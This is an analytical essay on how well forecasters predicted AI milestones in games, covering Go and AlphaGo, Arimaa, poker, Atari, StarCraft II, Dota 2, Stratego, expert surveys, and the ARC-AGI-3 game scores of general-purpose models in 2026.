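A simple calculation shows how two people can get such different dates from similar data. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists Zen's rank on the KGS server as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Suppose a forecaster starts from 5 dan in 2012. If the champion is a certain number of stones stronger and programs gain a steady number of ranks a year, then

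crossover year = 2012 + gap / yearly gain.

| Gap to the champion | Half a rank a year | One rank a year | Zen's rate from 2009 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 stones | 2020 | 2016 | 2015 |
| 5 stones | 2022 | 2017 | 2016 |
| 8 stones | 2028 | 2020 | 2018 |
| 10 stones | 2032 | 2022 | 2019 or 2020 |

If programs improve at the long-run rate of one rank a year, a gap to the champion of ten stones instead of five delays the crossover from 2017 to 2022. Halving the rate while keeping the gap at five stones causes the same delay. Forecasters mostly argued about the rate of improvement, but they needed to know the size of the gap just as accurately.

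All these gaps are defensible. computer-go.info treats a 9-dan professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur, which is four stones above Zen. A champion is stronger than the typical 9-dan professional, which could add a stone. The eight-stone gap comes from DeepMind's ratings, which put Lee Sedol 1,600 points above Crazy Stone, at 200 points per stone. DeepMind published those ratings only in 2016, so nobody could have used them in 2012. Bostrom must have assumed a gap of about ten stones, since he expected progress of one dan a year to take about a decade. Yamashita's four years would follow from a four-stone gap, counting from Zen's rank of 5 dan in June 2011, but he may have reached the figure in another way.

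Handicap games against professionals avoid part of this problem because they measure the gap directly. Müller lists MoGo's wins over an 8-dan professional with eight stones in 2008 and a 9-dan professional with seven stones in 2009. Zen beat Takemiya with four stones in 2012. The handicap fell by three stones from 2009 to 2012, and anyone who extended that trend would have expected an even game in 2016.

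That would have been an excellent forecast from three games. It would also have been rather lucky, because the trend stopped immediately afterwards.

### The same method three years later

Most players polled in 2012 did not foresee that progress would soon slow down. In a poll in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), 22 of the 27 voters expected a program to hold 7 dan consistently within two years. One participant wrote that even two years "would be a major slowdown in progress". A program first entered the 7-dan range nearly four years later, and only briefly.

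The handicap record also showed no recent progress. In 2015 Müller said that programs sometimes beat professionals with a four-stone handicap and lost with three. The day before his talk, two professionals had each beaten Zen even when it had four stones. A forecaster who started from that four-stone gap and assumed the old rate of one stone a year would have predicted parity in 2019, or in 2023 at half that rate. Using only the record since 2012, she could not have predicted a date, because there was no progress to extrapolate.

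Brundage accepted that the slowdown would probably have led Yamashita to revise his forecast, but doubted that any extrapolation would have put the crossover ten or more years away. That doubt seems misplaced, because at a quarter of the old rate, programs would have needed sixteen years to gain four stones.

Forecasters in 2015 disagreed even about how strong the programs already were. In the discussion under phillip1882's poll, one member put the best at about 6 dan on powerful hardware. Another objected that they deserved that rank only in very fast games, and that a version of Zen playing more slowly was only 3 dan. The three-rank difference equals three years of progress at the long-run rate. Ratings from games between programs might have helped, but the server that produced them was down from 2012 to 2015, according to Yamashita (2020) in *CGOS max rating graph*. His graph of its records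 therefore goes straight from slow progress before 2012 to a big jump in 2016.

One case can't settle how much credit Yamashita deserves for his 2011 forecast. The programs whose progress he extrapolated did not overtake people in 2015, and a different kind of program did so in 2016. But a trend line over decades may average slow periods and new methods together, as his had with Monte Carlo tree search. If so, he was right to ignore what the next method would be.

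### Signs of a new method

By the time Go programs had stalled, some researchers had already published the main parts of the method that would replace them. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey presented a neural network trained on professional games. According to Chess Programming Wiki, it beat the traditional program GNU Go in 86% of games without looking ahead. The wiki also lists an *MIT Technology Review* article from that month with a headline about how neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players.

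The result was less impressive than the headline. A score of 86% against GNU Go implies a lead of about 315 Elo points, or between one and two ranks. One of the forum's members put old rule-based programs at about 6 kyu. If GNU Go was typical of them, the network was around 5 kyu, about nine ranks below Zen.

The speed at which such networks improved was more striking. Tian and Zhu's networks, also without search, reached 3 dan about a year later. That is a gain of seven ranks in a year, though the figure relies on a rough conversion. Programs had normally gained one rank a year. At a tournament in Japan in early October 2015, a new program called nlp, which simply played its network's first choice, came third. Yamashita (2015) reports the result in *2015 CGF Open* and explains that nlp had learned from full-sized games before 9×9 ones.

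DeepMind's interest in Go was public too. In December 2014 four researchers, including David Silver and Aja Huang, released a paper on a move-prediction network. Huang answered questions about it on a mailing list for Go programmers, in the thread *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014). Yamashita asked him whether the network took 0.15 seconds for one position or for 128. That is the difference between about seven positions a second and more than 850, which matters a great deal when using the network in a tree search.

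Combining networks with search was an obvious next step, and Müller listed it among his challenges for the field. He thought networks without search played "much nicer looking" Go than his group's program Fuego but made a few blunders per game, and he asked how a search could use an evaluation that was strong but slow. In June 2015 a member of the Go forum sketched an answer: a network would quickly propose a few candidate moves, and a Monte Carlo search would choose between them. This fairly describes half of AlphaGo, four months before the Fan Hui games. He still refused to name a date, arguing that progress had come in jumps whenever someone had a new idea and that it was too early to tell what networks would add.

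The signs should have changed the odds, though he was right that they didn't provide a date. Someone who expects a milestone in about ten years, with an equal chance each year, should give it about a 7% chance of happening in the next year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question about 2016 alone stood at roughly 20% before the announcement and about 90% afterwards. A steady 20% a year implies an even chance within about three years and 67% within five, which is close to Bowling's view.

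Twenty per cent seems about right given what was public. The networks were improving very fast and the hardware was affordable, since Tian and Zhu had trained theirs on four graphics processors. But nobody had shown publicly that a network combined with search could beat a professional, and the best programs still needed a four-stone handicap. Many experts would have given a much lower probability. Angela Guess, on Dataversity, quotes a report that earlier that January leading AI experts outside Google had questioned whether a breakthrough could come soon. Coulom said, "It happened faster than I thought". David Fotland, another veteran Go programmer, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

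We can't refute the ten-year forecasts with a single event, because events with a 7% chance sometimes happen. AlphaGo's win in 2016 is about three times as likely under a 20% forecast as under a 7% one, which is a reason to trust forecasters like Bowling only moderately more.

### Forecasting the Lee Sedol match

Forecasting became much easier after the announcement, because forecasters then knew that AlphaGo existed, how strong it had been in October and how its strength changed with hardware. They also had five official games to study.

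Lee Sedol said before the match that he expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. This was a good forecast for the version of the program that had beaten Fan Hui in October, though it became famous as a misjudgement. DeepMind rated that version at 3,144. Lee, at about 3,500, would be expected to win 89% of games against it. At that rate he would win a five-game match 5–0 or 4–1 about 90% of the time, and the program would win the match about once in a hundred tries. He missed the program's improvement in the five months after October.

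Brundage tried to estimate part of the improvement. DeepMind had tested how AlphaGo's Elo rating changed with the number of graphics processors at two seconds per move, and he extended that trend to roughly the equivalent of five minutes per move. That is 150 times the computation, or slightly more than seven doublings. Elo rose by an average of about 60 points per doubling in those tests, so the extra computation would add about 430 points to the October rating, bringing it close to the 3,500 that Brundage read off his graph.

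A program rated 3,500 would have had an even chance against Lee. Brundage warned that hardware might help less at higher levels, but he expected better methods to make the program stronger still. He also noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, seemed confident and could see how the current AlphaGo was doing against the October version. From this he concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance", but he gave no probability. The version that played Lee was about 240 points stronger than he had projected.

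Crowd forecasts were slightly more cautious. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), a question on a public forecasting site, opened on 2 February and drew 571 forecasters. On the eve of the match, they gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, little changed since early February. Metaculus had 64%. The page now shows a final forecast of 98%, but forecasters reached that figure after the match had begun.

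A 65% chance of winning a five-game match corresponds to a 58% chance in each game, or a lead of about 56 Elo points. The crowd's forecast therefore matches a rating of around 3,560, close to Brundage's projection. Forecasters could also have reached 65% from different beliefs, such as that AlphaGo was probably far stronger than Lee but might be far weaker.

People have remembered these forecasts as worse than they were. Yudkowsky, who lost money betting against AlphaGo, recalled years later that superforecasters, the people with the best records on such questions, had given it about a 20% chance. Others in the discussion challenged him with the 65% and 64% figures. He replied that those included everyone on the two sites, while he meant only the superforecasters. He may be right about some individuals, but the public averages favoured AlphaGo.

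These forecasts were better than the earlier ones mainly because forecasters had better information. Before the announcement, they had to guess whether a new kind of program would appear, who would build it and how strong it would be. By February, they only had to guess how much a known program would improve in five months, and they could use the curve of its own strength against hardware instead of a trend across other developers' programs. But only DeepMind had the most useful information, because it could play the new version against the old one at any time.

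### Would a forecast conditional on effort have worked?

Brundage believed that his adjustments for hardware, data and effort could also have improved forecasts made before the announcement. He wanted researchers to regularly publish forecasts for different levels of all three. Until they do, he argued, breakthroughs "may seem more surprising than they really should be".

Brundage cites Alex Champandard's account of a gathering of game AI experts about a year before AlphaGo. According to Champandard, they generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. They were right, but they gave no figure for the speed-up and, as far as his account shows, didn't predict that anyone would make the effort.

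Müller's 2015 talk shows how little outsiders knew about DeepMind's work. He complained that there was "No coordinated effort to build a top program" while DeepMind was making such an effort. He was better placed than almost anyone to know about it, since he cited the Silver and Huang paper in the same talk and had published with Huang in 2013. However, he was complaining about Go programmers who didn't share their work, so he may not have been thinking about companies at all.

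Knowing only that Facebook and DeepMind were both working on Go would not have been enough either, because their teams differed so much in size. By Brundage's count, Facebook had only one or two people on Go, far fewer than DeepMind.

The probability of success depends on effort in a simple way:

P(success) = P(effort) × P(success with effort) + P(no effort) × P(success without effort).

Suppose a forecaster in early 2015 thought that a large, well-funded project would have a 50% chance of beating a top professional by the end of 2016, and that small teams would have a 3% chance. (These numbers are invented.) If she thought there was a 10% chance that such a large project existed, her overall forecast would be 8%. At 30%, it would be 17%, and if she knew about DeepMind's team, it would be 50%. Two forecasters who agreed about Go and computers could therefore differ by a factor of about six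 because they had different beliefs about what DeepMind was doing.

Probably no one could have filled in the 50% either. Hardware is the easiest part of effort to measure. Zen reached 5 dan on 26 processor cores, and 2,000 cores would be a little over six doublings from there. At the 100 points per doubling that Grace reported for earlier Monte Carlo programs, the extra cores would add about 630 points, well under half of the 1,600 between Crazy Stone and Lee Sedol. Müller notes that a parallel search for Go could already use up to 2,000 cores, and that a version of Fuego had used such a search at tournaments in 2014 and 2015, but he judged that the gap to the best humans was still large.

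A forecast based on hardware alone would therefore have been too low. A forecaster also had to assume that a strong team would make networks and search work together, and no chart related the number of researchers to rating points. Such an effort did succeed, but that was much harder to predict before anyone had tried.

One of Brundage's later forecasts shows that whether a trend continues can depend on how much computing power and game experience researchers use. At the start of 2017, he extrapolated from AI's progress on Atari video games and gave an 80% chance that the best median score would reach 300 to 500% of a professional game tester's by the end of the year. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) marked the forecast as true because a system called Ape-X had reached 434%. But Ape-X used far more computing power and game experience than earlier systems. The best median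 score he knew of with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%, from a system called Rainbow. Marc Bellemare, an Atari AI expert he consulted, said that comparing the new scores with the old was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers" than progress in the technology.

Across all his forecasts for 2017, Brundage got a Brier score of 0.22. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. He did best on subjects he knew well and where he could extend a measured trend. He did worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or on a sense that a field was "hot". Outsiders had roughly this kind of evidence about neural networks and Go in 2015.

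## Did other games see sudden jumps, and were they forecast?

In April 2015, six months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a program won a long-running contest against people in a board game called Arimaa. Programs have since reached top level at poker, Atari video games, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Stratego. Comparing Go with these games can show whether its jump was unusual, though few of them have records good enough to measure a jump. Arimaa has the best records, because its organisers held a match between people and the strongest program every year, and the programmer who finally won published how much several of his improvements strengthened his program.

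### Arimaa's yearly matches

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented Arimaa in 2002 because Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov. He wanted a game that people could play with an ordinary chess set but that would be hard for computers. Syed (2015) recalls offering $10,000 in 2003 for a program that could defeat the top human players before 2020. A player may take up to four steps in a turn, with one piece or several, so a position has about 17,000 legal moves on average, compared with around 35 in chess. Each piece moves only one square per step, so the board changes slowly and people can plan ahead by recognising patterns.

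Every year, the best Arimaa program, running on ordinary desktop hardware, played three human defenders. According to the match record on the game's official website, programs won 3 of 43 games from 2004 to 2008 and 12 of 54 from 2009 to 2014. In 2015 the program Sharp won 7 of 9.

The programs had won two of nine games the year before. Under the Elo formula, going from two wins in nine to seven means going from about 220 points behind the opponents to about 220 ahead, a gain of about 440 points. Nine games are too few to measure this well, and the human defenders changed from year to year. Wu's *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* gives two other measures to compare it with, Sharp's ratings on the game's server at two minutes a move and the program's gains in fast games against its own earlier versions.

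| Version | Server rating | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,513 | – |
| 2010 | 2,035 | Untested |
| 2011 | 1,980 | Untested |
| 2012 | 2,117 | 100 to 250 |
| 2014 | 2,172 | About 200 |
| 2015 | 2,487 | About 400 |

From 2012 to 2015, Sharp gained about 600 points against its own earlier versions but only 370 on the server. As in chess and Go, games between versions of the same program seem to have exaggerated the progress. But the gain in the final year was large on every measure.

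That gain was 315 points on the server ratings. Sharp had been gaining 110 points a year since 2008, so the 2015 version was about two years ahead of that trend. Since 2010 it had been gaining only 34 points a year, which would make the 2015 version eight years ahead. The later start is probably fairer, because Sharp was new in 2008 and much of its early progress was catching up with other programs. Neither figure reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

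### What was in the 400 points

Wu tested almost every change by playing at least several hundred games against older versions. He reports the value of four of the changes he made for 2015:

| Change | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Generating the urgent moves first | 80 |
| Placing pieces near those they narrowly outrank | Nearly 80 |
| Not crowding strong pieces together | 35 |
| Allowing for last-minute attacks by a losing opponent | 15 |
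| The rest of the year's gain | About 190 |

The last row is the 400 minus the other rows. This assumes that the gains add up, which may not be exactly true. Wu attributes part of Sharp's progress to many small refinements and faster code.

The first change had a long history. Sharp used the same kind of tree search as chess programs, which saves time if it examines good moves early. In 2011 Wu had trained a statistical model on games by strong players to rank all the legal moves in a position. The expert's move was in the top 1% of the ranking in 81% of test positions, and in the top 20% in more than 99%. But ranking the moves in one position took a tenth of a second, so Sharp could do it only for the current position, not for the many positions it reached by looking ahead.

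Four years later, Wu found a fast substitute. He wrote rules that directly produced the moves most likely to matter, such as threatening a capture or rescuing a piece. When the rules missed an important type of move that experts had played, he added a rule for it. The finished rules produced about 3% of the legal moves. By Sharp's own evaluation, these moves provided about 97% of the advantage that the expert's move had over passing. Sharp could then search the other moves less deeply.

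No change in the table accounts for more than a fifth of the 400 points. But Wu credits a "significant part" of his two years of progress to a few innovations, and the four listed here make up about half of the last year's gain. The jump apparently came from several improvements that happened to fall between two tournaments. If the same improvements had been spread over five years, at 80 points a year, they would have looked like a fairly fast trend.

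Sharp's progress also shows that a jump doesn't need a large project. Wu first entered the contest in 2008 and worked on the program for seven years. The contest rules limited him to ordinary hardware. He gave luck some of the credit in Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile David Wu AB 11*, saying that "one of the experiments I tried this year led to a huge improvement".

### Could anyone have forecast the Arimaa result?

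The organisers wrote that they were confident people would dominate Arimaa "for years to come", and the match results gave little reason to doubt it. In the six years from 2009 to 2014, the programs won two, three, one, three, one and two games, with no upward trend.

A forecaster who used the ratings would have done better. In 2014, she could have taken the programs to be 220 points behind the defenders, as the last match implied. As with Go, she would have had to choose between two rates measured over different periods. At 110 points a year, the programs would have drawn level in 2016, and at 34 points a year, in late 2020. Her forecast would have been between one and nearly six years late.

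Better information became available shortly before the match. Sharp won all 18 of its games in that year's computer championship and a preliminary fast tournament, then won 28 and lost 2 in screening matches against people. Wu still calls the victory a surprise to everyone and thinks some luck was necessary. With hindsight, he also thinks the steady improvement since 2009 made it "a good bet" that chess-style search would eventually be enough. That bet would have been right about the method, but it didn't include a date.

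### Poker and Atari

Poker has no comparable record. Players hide their cards and luck matters a great deal, so it takes many thousands of hands to tell a slightly better player from a slightly worse one. By 2015 Bowling's program had essentially solved a two-player version with fixed bet sizes. The no-limit version has a vastly larger tree of possible games because players may bet any amount they have.

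Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to a team of professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2015. Its successor, Libratus, ran on a supercomputer and beat four professionals in January 2017. Most outsiders could see only these two matches, which were too few to establish a trend. Facebook and Carnegie Mellon then developed Pluribus, which beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Training it took about $150 worth of rented computing, a small fraction of what Libratus had needed. Since Pluribus played a harder game with far less computing, most of the advance must have come from better methods.

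Atari research had more data, but a forecaster could easily extend the wrong line. Researchers usually score a program on a set of 57 games and compare it with a professional game tester:

normalised score = (program − random play) / (tester − random play).

A score of 100% means that the program matches the tester. The median score over the 57 games rose quickly, and Brundage successfully extrapolated it at the start of 2017. But the median depends only on the middle game when the games are ranked by score, so a program can have a high median without beating the tester at every game. A program that wins at 95% of the games still fails to beat the tester at about three.

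DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human tester's score on all 57 Atari games in March 2020, more than two years after Ape-X had reached a median human-normalized score of 434%. Forecasters could not have predicted that delay from the median. They would have needed to track the worst games separately, where scores had long stayed close to those of random play. Those flat scores gave no more warning of a jump than the flat scores of Jones's 9×9 Hex players did below their threshold.

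### StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Stratego

StarCraft is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. In *What follows AlphaStar for Academic AI Researchers?*, Weber (2019) recalls challenging researchers ten years earlier to build a professional-level program for the first StarCraft. Programs competed every year and rose in the public player rankings, but remained far below professional level.

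In November 2016, DeepMind and Blizzard announced a project on StarCraft II, which Blizzard makes. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* traces what happened next. In March 2018, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind said he didn't know whether the program could beat the best players. When asked on 3 November if it could play against people that day, he said it was "still a bit early in the research". On 12 December the program, AlphaStar, beat a professional known as TLO in five straight games.

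Vinyals had more information than anyone outside DeepMind and still sounded cautious less than six weeks before the win. He may have been keeping a secret, or unwilling to promise anything. Either way, outsiders learned nothing useful from his answer, and they couldn't infer from Weber's decade of competitions how fast a different kind of program would improve.

AlphaStar then beat MaNa, a stronger professional. Part of its advantage was that a program can give commands faster than human hands can. For tests on the public server in 2019, DeepMind limited its reflexes to those of experienced players. Scientific American reports that it reached the top 0.5% of players on the European server after 27 days of training. The final version, trained for 44 days, could beat 99.8% of players, according to DeepMind figures quoted in Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at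 video game Starcraft 2* (2019). Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaStar therefore did not clearly surpass the best humans.

AI for Dota 2 improved on a similar schedule. OpenAI's program lost to professional teams in August 2018 and beat the reigning world champions eight months later, in April 2019, after about ten months of training on a very large number of processors. The teams agreed to use only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI's researchers could follow the program's rating as it trained, while the public saw only occasional matches.

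Stratego is a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces. DeepMind's DeepNash, a project with a large budget, became one of the top three players on an online server in 2022, but it wasn't shown to be better than the best humans. Another team's program surpassed the best humans in 2025, using only a few thousand dollars of computing. A forecaster who assumed that this would take a bigger project than DeepNash would have been wrong.

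### How long did programs take to cross the human range?

AI Impacts has estimated how long programs took to go from beginner to the best human level in several games. Its *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* covers the game Americans call checkers.

| Game | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
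| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |

The end dates are better supported than the start dates. For chess, AI Impacts relies on a diagram that puts a 1957 program at a rating of 800, and could not find the data behind it. Korzekwa (2020) dates the first beginner-level StarCraft program to 1998, based on private conversations with people who write such programs. In his table he labels AlphaStar superhuman on its arrival in 2018, but in the text he claims only that it was at a "broadly high professional level". His StarCraft record also spans two games, since the early programs played the original StarCraft and AlphaStar played StarCraft II.

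These durations are evidence against one popular explanation of sudden victories. Yudkowsky has argued that the gap in intelligence between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If so, a steadily improving program should spend a long time below human level and then pass through the human range very quickly.

Chess was nearly the reverse, with about three quarters of the rating points that programs gained up to July 2020 falling inside the human range, if one accepts joining ratings from different pools of players. The first program that could play a complete game, in 1957, apparently already played like a human beginner. Programs then had to gain about 2,080 points to reach 2882, the highest recorded human rating. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558 on the Swedish list.

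The explanation works better if restricted to professionals. At the average pace of about 43 points a year, a chess program needs 33 years to go from beginner to master at 2200, but only nine to go from the grandmaster level of 2500 to Carlsen's peak. Grace estimates that Go programs passed beginner level before 1987. They first beat a professional on even terms in October 2015, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player nineteen months later, in May 2017. Go programs therefore spent about 95% of the time between passing beginner level and beating the top-ranked player below professional level. Newspapers mostly covered the last nineteen months.

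AlphaGo's unusual speed shortened this last part, but it would have been short anyway. The Fan version of AlphaGo was about 360 points behind Lee Sedol. Programs gaining the usual 200 points a year would have closed that gap in less than two years.

Programs can take many years to cross the range of human skill in a game and still make much of that progress suddenly. If they covered half the range in nineteen years and the other half in one, AI Impacts' table would show twenty years, just as it would for steady progress. StarCraft may well have followed this pattern, since Weber still saw a large gap between programs and professionals after ten years of competitions. AI Impacts' figures are good evidence that the human range is wide in games, but they don't rule out surprising jumps within it.

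Programs have crossed the range of human skill much faster in some tasks outside games. According to AI Impacts (2020), they took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. That range is narrower than the one from novice to world champion, though, and the score is a percentage with a fixed maximum.

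### What did experts expect?

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016, about two months after the Lee Sedol match, and asked when each of 32 milestones, several of them in games, would become "feasible". At least 24 people answered for each milestone, and the combined forecasts gave 20 of the 32 at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

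Zhang and several of the same researchers repeated many of the questions in late 2019. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, compare the two sets of answers with events up to January 2022. These are the dates by which respondents gave each game milestone a 50% chance:

| Milestone | Asked in 2016 | Asked in 2019 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human at Angry Birds | August 2020 | October 2022 | Not reached by January 2022 |
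| Win at poker | Mid-2021 | Not asked | July 2019 |
| Win at all Atari games | Late 2033 | 2024 | March 2020 |

AI reached the poker milestone two years earlier than forecast and the Atari milestone more than thirteen years earlier. It reached the milestone for Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down structures with a slingshot, later than the 2016 forecast. Respondents had expected that milestone to come first.

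A 50% date is the middle of a forecast, so missing it by years need not be a serious error. If the respondents expected the same chance of success every year, the 2016 Atari forecast implies about a 14% chance of success by March 2020, and the poker forecast about a 35% chance by July 2019. The Angry Birds forecast implies about a 40% chance that the game would still be unbeaten in January 2022. These figures are rough because the real forecasts had other shapes. Only Atari looks like much of a surprise, and one surprise among three milestones isn't strong evidence that the experts were badly calibrated.

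The 2019 respondents moved the Atari date about nine years closer, probably because scores had risen so much. They still expected it to take at least four years, but DeepMind published Agent57 within six months.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how many milestones were reached in total. The 2016 forecasts implied that about 3.9 would be reached by January 2022, with a range of 1 to 7, and two were. For the milestones in the 2019 survey, the forecasts implied 1.65, and one was reached. The experts expected roughly the right amount of progress, or slightly too much, but were wrong about which milestones would be reached.

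This check matters because early arrivals are noticed first. By January 2022, a milestone forecast for 2033 could have arrived early but could not yet have been late. The milestones reached so far therefore include too many that beat their forecasts, and looking only at those makes the experts seem too cautious even if they aren't.

### When the question is unclear

Whether a forecast was early or late depends on what counts as success. In the 2016 survey, a milestone was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year of choosing to try. This is close to the kind of forecast Brundage wanted, since it assumes the effort, but nobody can prove it wrong until a laboratory makes the attempt. If Facebook and Carnegie Mellon finished their poker program in 2019, the milestone may already have been feasible in 2018, which would make the forecast three years late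 instead of two. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked instead when someone would achieve each milestone and make it public. That date is easier to check and should normally be later, which may be why the Angry Birds forecast became two years later.

The poker milestone was to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Libratus beat professionals one at a time in 2017, but the World Series is a tournament with many players at each table. Zhang and colleagues counted Pluribus as meeting the milestone, although it never entered the tournament either. If Libratus were counted instead, the date forecast in 2016 would be more than four years too late.

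The 2016 StarCraft milestone required a program to beat the best players at least half the time while watching a video of the screen. AlphaStar got its information through a special interface to the game, and some players could still beat it. It therefore did not strictly meet the milestone, although most people who heard that it had defeated professionals would probably have said it did.

The wording of a question can also change the forecast. Researchers ask some respondents for the year by which an event has a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), answers to the first question implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 17 years, while answers to the second implied 34 years. The researchers average the two because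 they don't know which is more accurate. A median date from such a survey is therefore much less exact than it looks.

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 250 of whom considered each task. Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks, even if they thought someone had already achieved them. One was to beat novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play, which tests how quickly a program learns rather than how well it eventually plays. Respondents gave this at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They answered similarly for tasks that some people would say AI can already do, so the forecast dates partly reflect how strictly respondents read the questions.

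Grace and colleagues also asked how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if each of several inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or the progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. The estimates varied enormously, and the many answers of exactly 0% or 100% suggest that some people misunderstood the question. Respondents did not attribute progress to any single input. In Arimaa, where the hardware stayed ordinary, and in poker, where training became far cheaper, ideas and programming must have mattered more than the respondents' average answer suggests.

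### Which games get remembered

A game gets attention when a program beats its champion, and people then look back at what came before, which favours stories of sudden success. Few people outside the field followed the ten years of slow improvement that Weber's challenge produced, but AlphaStar made the news within weeks. The record also leaves out games that companies tried privately and gave up on, because nobody publishes a list of them.

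Well-funded laboratories also choose their games. DeepMind announced its StarCraft project eight months after the Lee Sedol match, when its researchers had good reason to think that their methods would carry over. If laboratories prefer games where a large effort looks likely to succeed, progress in those games will speed up soon after they start work, and we can't conclude that the same effort would have worked as quickly in a game chosen at random. DeepNash is a partial exception, since DeepMind made a large effort and still didn't show that the program could compete with the best players.

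Syed designed Arimaa to resist computers, and he fixed the prize, the deadline and the hardware rules long before anyone knew the result. That makes it a fairer test than a game that became famous only because a machine won. Arimaa still saw a jump of two to eight years' progress.

Requiring a long rating record creates a bias in the other direction, towards games with steady progress, as one of Christiano's readers pointed out about chess. For poker, Dota 2, StarCraft II and Stratego, outsiders had only a few matches or a rough ladder rank, which isn't enough to calculate how many years ahead of trend the AI systems were.

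That leaves only three games in which the largest jump can be estimated in years: about four in chess, two to eight in Arimaa, and two to fourteen in Go, depending on the version of AlphaGo and the starting point. Go may well have had the largest jump, but its range overlaps with Arimaa's, where the jump came from a hobbyist's program running on a desktop computer.

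## What do the game scores of general-purpose models show?

AlphaGo, Sharp and AlphaStar were each built to win one game. Developers train each general-purpose model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, for writing, programming and many other tasks, and testers then give it games it wasn't built to play. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI learns new skills, released a set of games for such tests.

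The best model scored 0.50%. By early September the best score under the same basic conditions was 62.7%, and by November several models were listed at close to 100%. This jump looks more abrupt than AlphaGo's, probably in large part because of the scoring scale.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 small turn-based games, also called ARC-AGI-3. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the rules are or how to win. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they tried to make the games unlike existing ones. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

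Players earn credit for finishing levels in few moves. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the model needs a,

level score = (h / a)²,

up to a limit slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. At five times as many it would get 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt there. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. The final score is the average over all games. Only moves count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them without losing points, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out.

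To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with ten people trying each game. It kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, h is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers finished each one. To score 100%, a player must finish every level as efficiently as the typical finisher, and most people score lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48%.

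### From 0.50% to 62.7%

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 games that it keeps off the internet. At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, ahead of models from Google (0.40%), OpenAI (0.20%) and xAI (0.10%). The next two releases brought no progress. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 only 0.18%, which surprised ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, because both models had improved on many other tests. The scores then rose quickly:

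| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The early scores are too low to be very informative. A model that finishes only the first of a game's five levels, as efficiently as a person, gets 6.7% for that game. If it does this in four of the 55 games and finishes nothing else, its total is about 0.5%. The first levels are deliberately easy, and a program that presses keys at random can sometimes pass one.

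The scores aren't strictly comparable either. ARC Prize changed its instructions when it tested Opus 4.8, more explicitly inviting models to carry notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* says it did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the testers also ran out of time to try that model at its highest reasoning effort. These differences could change individual scores, but they can hardly explain a hundredfold rise.

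Opus 5 reached a score of 30% in July, years earlier than a forecaster would have predicted by extending the early scores. Those scores rose by one percentage point between March and June, or about four a year, and at that rate they would have reached 30% in about 2033.

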